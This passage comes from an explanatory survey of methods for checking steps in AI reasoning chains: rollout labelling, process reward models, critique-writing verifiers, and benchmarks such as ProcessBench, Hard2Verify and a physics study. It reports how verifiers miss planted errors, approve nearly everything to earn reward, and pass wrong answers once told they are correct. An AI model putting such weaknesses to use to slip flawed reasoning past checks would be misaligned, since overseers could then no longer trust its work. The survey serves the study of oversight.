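| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The number in the middle had no measurable effect on any of the judges. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges rejected most wrong answers, but they accepted more of them when the reasoning had been altered to match, even though the altered reasoning contained more false lines. The judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted most wrong answers whether or not the reasoning had been altered.

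CoT-Pass@K also differs much less from Pass@K on newer models. With 64 attempts, the average gap was 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one. Better reasoning could explain the smaller gap, but judges that miss planted errors can't confirm this. Some of the remaining gap comes from judges that run out of tokens before giving a verdict, which CoT-Pass@K counts as a failure to approve.

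The audit also has limits. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used each changed number, so some changes may not have affected the rest of the reasoning. The newer models they tested had no more than 9 billion weights, and they tested none of the leading companies' best judges. The judges must also respond to something in the reasoning, because Qwen3.6 approved only 62% of the older models' correct answers, compared with 95% of the newer models'. It may be reacting to muddled or missing work rather than to a false figure in otherwise clear reasoning, which is where an overseer most needs help.

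The audit doesn't affect Wen and colleagues' theorem, since the proof involves no judge. But it removes much of the support for their claim that the trained model's extra successes came from sound reasoning.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, evaluated reasoning chains without asking a judge whether the steps were correct. To test how much a model's answer depended on its chain, they cut the chain short, as Lanham and colleagues had, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. They also removed the answer from the chain, gave the chain to another model, and checked whether that model reached the same result with and without seeing the question. If it did, the chain was complete enough to stand alone.

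In one study, researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. After training, the model's answers depended less on its written reasoning for 19 of the 40 kinds, and the reasoning became less complete for 17. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. On a matrix task, for example, the model's answers improved while its reasoning shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results to check.

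Training beforehand on a small number of good worked solutions raised both measures, similar to the 2022 finding that models that first imitated human solutions had low trace error rates. Adding the two measures to the reward also worked, with no loss of accuracy. These remedies don't require anyone to label individual steps, but they also don't directly reward true ones, so a chain could score well on both measures and still contain a false step like the $60,000.

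### Current practice

Answer checks remain central where answers can be checked, and recent work mostly tries to add to them. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the difficulty as using step scores without losing the reliability of the answer check, since a process reward model is itself a trained model that can be biased or exploited.

Proofs often have no final answer to check, so for them DeepSeek has returned to the kind of neural judge it avoided in training DeepSeek-R1. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning". They trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score the whole proof 1, 0.5 or 0, matching mathematicians' scores as closely as possible. They then trained a second model to write proofs that the verifier would score highly.

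A verifier rewarded only for its score could give a flawed proof the right score while listing faults that didn't exist, which is a trace error in the verifier's own reasoning. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and included its rating in the verifier's reward. The checker's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

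The model that writes the proofs must also assess them. Its reward is 76% based on the quality of the proof and 24% on the self-assessment, so reporting a flaw in a bad proof gets a higher reward than rating the proof as sound. Using a large amount of computation, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked its proofs.

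*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes feedback that is finer than step labels. DeepSeek first trains separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and programming, then combines more than ten of them into one. The combined model writes its own text, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant expert. It therefore gets feedback on every token without anyone defining or labelling steps. Because this feedback measures agreement with the expert, the combined model can also learn the expert's mistakes.

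## Labelling steps without human readers

A process reward model learns from labelled steps, and people label slowly, so developers have looked for ways to label steps automatically. Most of these methods start from the final answer, which a short program can check, and work back to the steps.

### Scoring a step by its rollouts

A prefix is a chain cut off after a given step. In the rollout method, a model completes the same prefix several times, and a program compares the final answer of each completion, or rollout, with the reference answer. The score of step t, the last step in the prefix, is

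c_t = rollouts from step t that end correctly / all rollouts from step t

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used eight rollouts per prefix. Suppose a developer trained a model on the machine problem, with a loss of $29,195 as the reference answer. Seven of the eight rollouts from step 2 reach this answer and one makes an arithmetic error, so step 2 scores 7/8, or 0.875. Step 3 contains the false $60,000. Six of the rollouts from step 3 use that figure and reach a gain of $109,491, but two recalculate the maintenance and reach the correct loss, so step 3 scores 2/8, or 0.25.

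The developer can train a verifier on these shares (soft labels) or convert them to yes or no (hard labels). With hard labels, a step usually counts as correct if at least one rollout succeeds, on the assumption that a false step can't lead to the right answer. Under this rule, step 3 is labelled correct.

The reference answer also has to be hard to reach by luck. If it were only "don't buy", a rollout could reach it with the wrong figures. The method, like training on final answers, can't be used on the finance director's new question, which has no reference answer yet. But the director may rely on a verifier that was trained on the method's labels.

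### Binary search over prefixes

Scoring every step takes a lot of computation. Luo and colleagues saved most of it by looking only for the first error in a chain with a wrong final answer. They tested the prefix that ends at the midpoint. If any rollout succeeded, they looked for the error in the second half, and if none did, in the first half. They then split that half in the same way. (Two AI systems in a dispute can narrow it to one line by similar halving.)

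They cut each solution into about 16 pieces. If the first error is in step 11 of 16, the search goes like this:

| Prefix tested | Rollouts that succeed | Where the first error must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps 1–8 | At least one | Steps 9–16 |
| Steps 1–12 | None | Steps 9–12 |
| Steps 1–10 | At least one | Steps 11–12 |
| Steps 1–11 | None | Step 11 |

The search takes four tests, or 32 rollouts. A scan from the first step would take 11 tests, or 88 rollouts, to reach the same step, and up to 15 tests if the error came later. For a 400-step chain, the search needs at most nine tests and the scan up to 399. Late errors are common in long chains. When Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro locate the first errors in a small model's failed attempts, more than 60% came after the 50th step.

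Luo and colleagues also stored the rollouts and searched the failed ones for more errors, preferring those that went wrong after a prefix from which the model usually succeeded. With the same amount of computation, their system produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from a step-by-step scan.

The search works only if the test is positive for every prefix before the first error and negative for every prefix that contains it. Suppose the error is in step 3 of 16, and each rollout from a prefix containing the error has a 10% chance of still reaching the correct answer. All eight rollouts from such a prefix then fail only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To reach step 3, the search tests the prefixes that end at steps 8, 4, 2 and 3. Three of these contain the error, and all three tests must be negative, which happens about 8% of the time. If the first test is positive by mistake, the search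 moves to steps 9–16 and wrongly places the error in one of those.

A scan from the top is slower but less fragile, since it only requires the test at step 3 to be negative, which happens 43% of the time. If the chance of recovery is 1%, the search succeeds 79% of the time and the scan 92%. Reasoning models recovered from most of the errors that researchers planted in their chains, so the condition that a model never recovers from an error is probably least realistic for the models people now use.

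### What a rollout score measures

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to treating a rollout score as a measure of whether a step is correct. The score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, which depends on the model that continues the chain, while the step's correctness doesn't.

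A model that usually rechecks its multiplications might correct the maintenance figure in seven rollouts out of eight. Step 3 would then score 0.875, the same as step 2, even though the $60,000 is still in it. A better model can therefore give a false step a higher score. On hard problems, a correct step can be labelled negative. If a model can finish a problem only one time in ten even from a correct step, there is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts will fail and the step will get a negative label.

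Luo and colleagues reduced both kinds of mistake by having the model attempt each question 32 times and dropping the questions it always or never solved. But a model that solves a question half the time may still repair some errors and fail after some correct steps.

Another remedy is to measure how much a step changes the success rate. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that the usual hard label is the same for a step that raises the rate from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. One of their alternatives divides the rate after the step by the rate before it and marks the step wrong if the ratio is too low. In the first machine example, the rate falls from 7/8 to 2/8, a ratio of 0.29, so step 3 would probably count as wrong despite its two successful rollouts. But if the model repaired the error almost every time, the rate would hardly fall. Small drops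 also take many rollouts to detect. Telling 60% from 55% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 780 on each side of the step.

### How much the noise matters

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared rollout labels with labels from two other sources. They trained verifiers with 7 billion weights on each kind of label. They first tested the verifiers on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people marked the first error. A verifier must identify that step or report that there is no error, and its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and error-free solutions. In the second test, the verifier picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

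| Source of labels | Training examples | F1 on ProcessBench | Correct answers when picking from eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd, an earlier public data set) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge reading each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The verifier trained on human labels was the best at locating wrong steps, and it used the least data. The one trained on Zhang and colleagues' own rollout labels was the best verifier for picking answers, though choosing the most common of the eight answers did slightly better, at 66.2%. This difference makes sense if a verifier trained on rollouts learns to predict whether a solution will reach the correct answer, since that is the skill needed for picking answers.

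Luo and colleagues reported that their labels beat human ones, but they tested this on selecting answers rather than finding wrong steps. With 64 solutions per problem from Gemini Pro, their verifier raised accuracy to 69.4%, compared with 67.6% for one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. They emphasise the gain over the 51% that the model scored on single attempts, but a plain majority vote already reached 67.2%.

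Rollout labels did worst on hard problems. On olympiad problems, the verifier trained on Zhang and colleagues' rollouts found the first error in 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3% of sound ones. The verifier trained on human labels found the first error in 35.7% and accepted about 90%. On grade-school problems the rollout-trained verifier had the higher F1, 74.0 against 68.2, probably because a model that can solve nearly all of the problems seldom fails after a correct step.

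A verifier trained on Math-Shepherd was particularly weak at finding wrong steps in solutions with correct final answers. It located 3.8% of these errors in ProcessBench, while the one trained on human labels located 38.2%.

### Cleaning the labels

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to keep a solution only if the rollouts and an AI judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 examples survived. A verifier trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. Their final 7-billion-weight verifier, trained on the 1.5 million examples left from an original 3 million, reached an F1 of 73.5. The filter requires a second round of labelling, and it still misses any error that the model repairs in its rollouts and the judge overlooks.

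They also tried stricter hard labels, counting a step as correct only if more than one of eight rollouts succeeded. Each increase in this threshold made the verifier worse. But *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps with very few successful rollouts behave like wrong steps labelled correct, often because the model corrected itself later. The two findings may be compatible, because a single success in eight could mean either a false step that the model later repaired or a correct step on a hard problem. Any fixed threshold mislabels one of these, and leaving such steps out of the training data avoids the error.

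In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two cases. An AI judge checks each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrects the step being scored. If it finds one, the rollout counts as a failure for the earlier step. In the machine example, the two rollouts that recalculated the maintenance would count as failures, so step 3 would score 0/8.

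Xie and colleagues compared the labels with human ones. For rollouts from one 7-billion-weight model, this correction raised the labels' F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.521 to 0.685. For another model, the gain was as small as 0.033. Before correction, the best labels came from one of the smallest models, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights, and scored 0.698. Labels from a general model with 32 billion weights scored 0.549. This fits the idea that a model good at repair produces worse labels, although the two models also differ in their training.

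The judge does not fix the labels of correct steps that the model failed to build on. To fix these, Xie and colleagues trained a verifier, replaced any label that differed sharply from the verifier's score with that score, and repeated the process.

| Training labels | F1 on ProcessBench |
| --- | --- |
| Raw rollouts | 30.4 |
| After removing rollouts with explicit corrections | 44.3 |
| After the verifier also revised the labels | 57.4 |

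In one solution, a step treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The verifier trained on raw rollouts scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final verifier scored it 35.8. In another solution, a step correctly converted the base-3 number 212 to 23. The raw-rollout verifier scored it only 40.3, and the final verifier scored it 89.1.

The final F1 is still well below the Qwen verifier's 73.5, a shortfall that Xie and colleagues attribute mainly to their smaller data set of 128,000 chains. The correction also misses unstated revisions, because the judge looks for explicit ones. If a rollout used $90,000 after the prefix had given $60,000, without stating the change, it would still count in favour of step 3.

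Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built repair into the verifier itself. For every step, it estimates a break probability (that the step introduces an error into a sound chain) and a repair probability (that the step fixes a broken one). If G is the probability that the chain contains no unresolved error, then

G after the step = G before × (1 − break) + (1 − G before) × repair

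Suppose G is 0.98 after step 2 of the machine chain. If step 3 has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.05, G falls to 0.10. If a later step recalculated the maintenance, with a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.01, G would return to 0.91. The drop at step 3 would locate the error, and the later recovery would show that it no longer affected the conclusion.

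The final value of G depends on every earlier step, so checking the final answer can adjust all the break and repair estimates. Gan and colleagues could therefore train on a fifth of PRM800K's human labels, along with three answer-checked chains for every human-labelled one. Their verifier beat Qwen's by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search for solutions and 2.1% when providing rewards for reinforcement learning.

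### Verifiers that write a critique first

The verifiers described so far are classifiers, which read a step and return a number. A generative verifier first writes a critique of the step, then uses it to give a score, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes. Writing the critique lets the verifier use more computation on a difficult step, which is also why a chain of thought helps a model solve a problem. An overseer can also read the critique.

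In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that such a verifier needs very little labelled data. They asked a reasoning model to check solutions from PRM800K step by step and kept 1,000 critiques whose verdicts all matched the human labels. These covered about 8,000 labels, 1% of the data set. Training their largest verifier on the critiques took 4.5 hours on a single processor. On ProcessBench, a 14-billion-weight version beat a classifier trained on 712,000 labels by up to 8 F1 points.

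The reasoning models needed some training. Without it, they sometimes solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Changing a few words of the instructions could change the F1 score by 3 to 4 points.

This approach saves on training but takes more computation to use. A classifier reads the solution once, while each of these critiques runs to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, which can be far longer than a short solution like the machine chain. Khalifa and colleagues also selected the critiques by their verdicts alone, and acknowledge that some may reach the right verdict by bad reasoning. A critique is itself a chain of thought, so an overseer who reads one has the same reasons to doubt that the reasoning produced the verdict.

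Xiong and colleagues instead trained their verifier by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the rollout label. They argue that training on a fixed set of critiques stops helping early. In one of their data sets, 70% of the labels were positive, so a verifier could earn a high reward by approving nearly everything. They prevented this by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. They also taught the model that writes the solutions to divide its work into steps that each have a single purpose, because splitting at blank lines often separated a sentence from its equation. The reward still depends on rollouts, so the verifier would earn no reward for correctly faulting the $60,000 if the rollouts had given step 3 a positive label.

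### Checking a summary of the chain

Long chains contain abandoned attempts and repeated calculations, which make them tiring for people to label and hard for verifiers to check. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) had a model reduce each chain to the steps that support its answer. The verifier then read this summary, identified the first wrong step and explained the error.

This made expert labelling practical, though the experts still had to annotate more than 40,000 solutions. To use their time well, the researchers ran the current verifier several times on each solution and mostly sent the experts the solutions on which its answers differed most. During reinforcement learning, the verifier lost a point if it was wrong about whether an error existed. If it correctly reported an error, its reward decreased with the distance between the step it named and the actual wrong step.

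On the project's own test set, without reference answers, the verifier correctly judged whether a solution contained an error in 83.1% of cases. When it also had to name the exact step, its accuracy was 71.9%. A much larger general model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, scored 75.2% and 61.0%. On the easier ProcessBench, the larger model named the exact step more accurately than the verifier.

The researchers also ran the verifier on 674,000 solutions that another group had accepted because their final answers were correct. It flagged 53,700 of them in at least six of eight runs. Experts examined 50 of these and agreed with 44 of the flags, which suggests that about 7.0% of all the solutions were faulty. Nineteen of the 50 had altered the problem or added a false condition, so an overseer should compare a solution's starting assumptions with the original question. Two of the six mistaken flags came from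 poor summaries that had introduced gaps into sound reasoning.

A summary could also hide a fault. If the summariser corrected the maintenance figure to $90,000, the verifier would have no error to find in step 3. If the summary kept only the net saving of $240,000, the verifier would have no multiplication to check. The director can avoid part of this problem by treating the summary, rather than the original chain, as the argument to check.

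### Proposing a correction

In intervention training (InT), a method from Yang and colleagues, a model replaces its first wrong step instead of scoring steps. The method builds on their experiment with the 334 failed problems, in which the model used a human solution to write the replacement. Writing a replacement takes one query instead of a set of rollouts at every prefix. Replacements are typically under 200 tokens, whereas full attempts average nearly 7,000.

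The researchers used rollouts to filter the results, keeping the 1,076 of about 4,500 hard problems for which at least one of 32 continuations from the replacement succeeded. They then trained the model on the replacement and the correct steps before the error, but not on the continuation. In a test on 235 problems, including the continuation in training reduced the number the model could solve from 202 to 111, perhaps because it discouraged the model from exploring other routes.

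After this preparation and ordinary reinforcement learning on answers, the model's score on a set of olympiad problems rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 23.5%. The paper reports an average lead of about 5.5 points across its benchmarks, but that average includes the training problems. The lead over the four test sets is 3.0 points.

The human solution matters more than these averages indicate. When the small model had to find and correct the error without that solution, its success rate on the 334 problems fell from 1.56% to 0.17%. The director would not have a human solution for a new question.

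## How well AI verifiers find the wrong step

Without a reference answer, a verifier would have to find the error in step 3 of the machine chain on its own. Researchers measure this ability on chains in which people have already marked the first error. The results depend heavily on what counts as finding the error.

### Detection and localisation

A verifier detects an error if it flags the chain as faulty, even if it picks the wrong step. It localises the error only if it identifies the first wrong step. Suppose a verifier flags step 6 of the machine chain, which multiplies the false net saving by the annuity factor. It has detected the error without localising it. The director would redo that multiplication, find it correct and perhaps dismiss the warning.

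Two rates describe detection:

sensitivity = faulty chains flagged / all faulty chains

specificity = sound chains passed / all sound chains

Sensitivity and specificity are each easy to maximise alone. A verifier that flags everything has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, and one that passes everything has the reverse. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 50% for both useless verifiers.

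F1, the harmonic mean behind the ProcessBench scores, is stricter because it counts localisation instead of detection:

F1 = 2 × L × S / (L + S)

F1 here is the harmonic mean of L, the share of faulty chains in which the verifier names the exact first error, and S (specificity), the share of sound chains it passes. In other fields, F1 usually combines precision and recall. A verifier that locates 60% of first errors and passes 96% of sound chains has an F1 of 74. A verifier that passes every chain scores zero because it locates no errors.

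### From word puzzles to olympiad problems

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) built an early test called BIG-Bench Mistake from 2,186 chains of reasoning written by Google's PaLM 2. The tasks were simple: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, deducing an order from clues, doing arithmetic and closing brackets. People without special expertise marked the first error in each chain, except in the bracket task, where a program did most of the marking. The human markers almost always agreed. In one chain, PaLM 2 dropped the word "hypochlorite" from its list in the fourth step, then restored it in the final answer.

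GPT-4, the best verifier at the time, judged only 52.9% of reasoning chains correctly. Models were better at repairing mistakes than at finding them, since their accuracy rose on all five tasks when researchers told them where the mistake was.

Reasoning models do much better. When von Recum and colleagues repeated the test, OpenAI's o3 scored between 64% and 92% depending on the task, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4. This comparison exaggerates the progress a little, because the GPT-4 scores match those Tyen and colleagues got by showing it the whole chain at once. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step separately, it had already scored 91% at tracking objects in 2023. The same method cut its score on logical deduction from 68% to 10%, so a verifier's score can depend as much on the prompting method as on the model.

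*ProcessBench* is harder. For it, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions that twelve open models had written to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error, using reference solutions. Three experts marked each solution, and the researchers added up to two more if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. The test therefore leaves out many errors whose location is debatable, so its scores probably overstate how well verifiers find errors. The solutions are also short, averaging between five and nine steps.

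Among correctly answered problems, the solution contained a wrong step in 3.5% of grade-school problems and 51.8% of problems from the hardest olympiad set. The share was 16% for the much newer models in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, though the subject and marking rules were different.

On ProcessBench, GPT-4o had an F1 of 61.9 in December 2024, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, had 87.9. Several 2026 papers use the test to compare smaller verifiers, so their scores don't show what the best current models can do. *VeryTrace* (2026), for example, describes a system that translates reasoning into a structured form before checking it, and that does well on the grade-school part. The paper reports that the system accepts 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejects 11.4% of sound ones, but these figures only measure whether it detects that a solution is faulty, not whether it finds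 the wrong step.

### Errors in the work of stronger models

The solutions in Hard2Verify came from stronger models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Pandit and colleagues chose 80 recent competition problems, most of them asking for a proof rather than a short answer, and kept 200 solutions. Marking them took experts more than 500 hours. Verifiers that had seemed competent on ProcessBench did badly:

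| Verifier | F1 on ProcessBench | F1 on Hard2Verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |

Llama's score of 2.5 and balanced accuracy of 49.4% together imply that it passed about 98% of sound solutions and located about 1% of errors, so it wasn't answering at random. Most weak verifiers failed in this way, by approving nearly everything. In one case, a fairly strong open verifier accepted a step that asserted a claim in general after the solution had proved it for only a single input.

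GPT-5 was the best of the 29 verifiers tested at finding the first error, with an F1 of 69.7. Its score rose to 75.7 when it had to judge every step and the researchers counted the first step it rejected as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more from this change, rising from 52.5 to 62.8, but many weaker models got worse. Deciding whether a solution contained any error was easier, and GPT-5 scored 89.5 on that task. These results date from October 2025, and developers have released stronger models since, so they are better read as a minimum for today's best verifiers.

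Pandit and colleagues also found that models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly, and took this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a verifier that approved every step would be right about the same share of steps as were written correctly. A higher share shows only that the model did better than approving everything.

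Longer reasoning helped verifiers, but majority voting over repeated judgments mostly didn't. When the open model gpt-oss-20B reasoned at length, its F1 for judging individual steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking the majority of up to 16 quick judgments from the same model made almost no difference, which is consistent with the model tending to miss the same errors each time.

### Lenient and strict verifiers

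Making a verifier stricter can improve one half of its score while lowering the other. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, adjusted strictness by changing the model's internal activity. Their verifiers wrote a paragraph about each step, with a blank line between paragraphs. The researchers averaged the model's activity at the blank lines before paragraphs that correctly rejected a false step, and separately at those before paragraphs that wrongly accepted one. They subtracted the second average from the first and added the difference to the model's activity while it checked new solutions.

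This made the verifier stricter and also changed what it wrote. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The unadjusted verifier had accepted the step, but the stricter version redid the sum and got x + 59. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model often leans towards a verdict before it writes its critique, which is then written only to justify that verdict. An overseer who reads a critique saying that a step is correct should therefore check whether it recalculates the step or just restates it.

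At the best setting, the adjustment cut missed errors by a third on one part of ProcessBench, and an opposite adjustment cut false alarms by more than half. Applying either adjustment to every solution increased the other kind of mistake. A selective version estimates whether the solution is sound before choosing which adjustment to apply. It raised the F1 of FARE-20B, a verifier based on gpt-oss-20B, from 41.5 to 51.1 on Hard2Verify, but the verifier still located only 37.3% of errors.

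### Where an error starts and where it shows

A verifier can also correctly detect an error but blame a later step. Suppose step 3 of the machine chain gave only the yearly maintenance cost of $60,000, and a later step gave the monthly bill as $7,500. A verifier reading in order might accept step 3, because nothing before it contradicts that figure, and then reject the later step, which is correct.

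*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure for finding the wrong step. It checks whether each step follows from what comes before and whether the next step follows from it. When a check fails, a model lists up to five suspect steps, rewrites each one and checks whether the inconsistency disappears. A final comparison selects the most likely source of the error.

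The procedure helped most on medical reasoning with planted errors. With one Qwen model, it located 40.0% of the errors, compared with 27.6% for a method that only checks forwards. But it also accepted fewer sound chains, 71.1% instead of 81.8%, so some of the gain may have come from being stricter. Locating errors becomes harder as the chain of dependencies lengthens, even when every step is simple arithmetic. On an addition task, the procedure's score fell from 98.4% at a depth of two to 56.5% at a depth of eight, while the forward method's score fell further, from 99.4% to 46.6%.

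### Eight verifiers on physics problems

*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, by Yeadon and colleagues, comes closer to the director's position because it tests recent verifiers on the unaltered work of recent models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 questions from a collection called Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a wrong step.

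The errors were hard to locate even for the people who created the reference labels. Physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 marked all 237, and GPT-5.5 challenged its verdicts. On the solutions that both the physicists and the AI models marked, they agreed 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named a wrong step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% expected from guessing. The lead author settled the disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label.

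Eight other verifiers then looked for the first error without a reference answer (Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also written a third of the solutions, was one of them):

| Verifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 59.5% |
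| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 63.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 84.4% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest sensitivity, but only because it flagged almost every solution. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the best overall and rarely flagged a correct solution, but it missed more than a quarter of the faulty ones.

On average, the verifiers located 26.1% of the errors. Disputed labels partly explain this low figure. On 19 solutions where the physicists and the AI models all chose the step marked wrong in the final standard, the verifiers located 38.2% of the errors, though these were probably also the most obvious ones.

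### What a reference answer adds

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the verifiers the reference answer, told them it was correct, and warned them that a right answer could still come from wrong reasoning.

| Average of the eight verifiers | Without the reference answer | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 79.6% |
| Exact localisation | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Errors missed | 38.3% | 16.5% |
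| Alarms placed after the first error | 20.9% | 34.7% |

The verifiers became much better at detecting that a solution was faulty, but they still identified the step containing the error less than 40% of the time. They also more often flagged a step after the actual error, as if they had worked backwards from the wrong answer.

Most of the improvement in detection comes from comparing the final answer with the reference answer. A program that did only this would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8% on these solutions, higher than any of the eight verifiers had unaided. It would flag all 83 solutions with wrong answers and pass the rest, but it could not locate any wrong step.

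The separate results for right and wrong answers fit this explanation. The reference raised sensitivity by 29.9 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, sensitivity fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0), which is no evidence of a gain, though the fall could be due to chance.

The study has only 24 such solutions, which limits what it can show, and the lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of them. Only two of the errors undermined the argument for the answer, so the study can't show how often verifiers miss an invalid argument that happens to reach the right answer. The other errors were harmless, and a verifier that misses one after learning that the answer is right has not necessarily failed an overseer who cares only about the decision.

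### Certifying the wrong answer

A second experiment provides stronger evidence because it changed only the reference answer for each solution. Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the verifiers that each solution's own wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions the verifiers flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true reference answer and 38.9 points lower than with no reference answer.

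Better verifiers were also misled. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions unaided but only 19% after the false certification, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%. In 177 cases, a verifier had originally named the exact first error. The false reference made the conclusion seem right, and the verifiers then passed 55% of these solutions, compared with 1% when the reference was true.

The opposite manipulation made the verifiers find errors that weren't there. When the researchers gave a wrong reference answer for 50 sound solutions, the flagging rate rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the new flags, the verifier blamed a step in the reasoning instead of only noting that the answers differed. An overseer who followed up such a flag would get a specific, plausible complaint about a correct step.

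Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that trusting a reliable reference is reasonable. But they judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed closely to be wrong or physically defective, so false certification can happen by accident. For example, the director might tell a verifier that a consultant had already confirmed the gain of $109,491. Getting a verdict before mentioning the consultant would be safer. When verifiers in the study committed to a verdict before seeing the true reference, localisation was 41.8%, the highest of any condition. Seeing the reference still led them to withdraw some correct alarms about solutions with right answers.

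### How often an alarm is right

Sensitivity and specificity don't tell an overseer how likely an alarm is to be right, because that also depends on how many chains are faulty in the first place. If the share of faulty chains is b, then

chance that an alarm is right = sensitivity × b / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

The top of the fraction counts true alarms, and the bottom adds the false ones. About 45% of the physics solutions were faulty, but a firm that uses a good model for routine work might see far fewer. The table applies Fable 5's sensitivity of 72.6% and specificity of 96.1% to different shares:

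| Share of chains that are faulty | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that a passed chain is faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 94% | 19% |
| 20% | 82% | 7% |
| 5% | 49% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.3% |

If 50 of 1,000 chains are faulty, the verifier flags 36 of them. It also flags 37 of the 950 sound chains, so only about half of its 73 flags are correct. The verifier is as good as before, but there are many more sound chains for it to flag by mistake.

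This creates a practical problem for the overseer as models improve. If most alarms are false, people start to ignore them, including the correct ones. A pass also becomes more reassuring, but mainly because errors are rare. When 5% of chains are faulty, a pass lowers the risk that a chain contains an error from 5% to 1.5%.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as the share changes, but they may not, because the errors that remain in a better model's work are likely to be subtler. In Hard2Verify, verifiers most easily caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models whose work they checked. The calculation also counts an alarm as correct if the chain contains any error, even if the verifier flags the wrong step or the error doesn't affect the decision.

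### False alarms in long chains

When a verifier judges every step separately, its false alarms compound just as a model's errors do. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound chain of 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If a verifier wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one step in a sound 400-step chain. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 7,800 steps.

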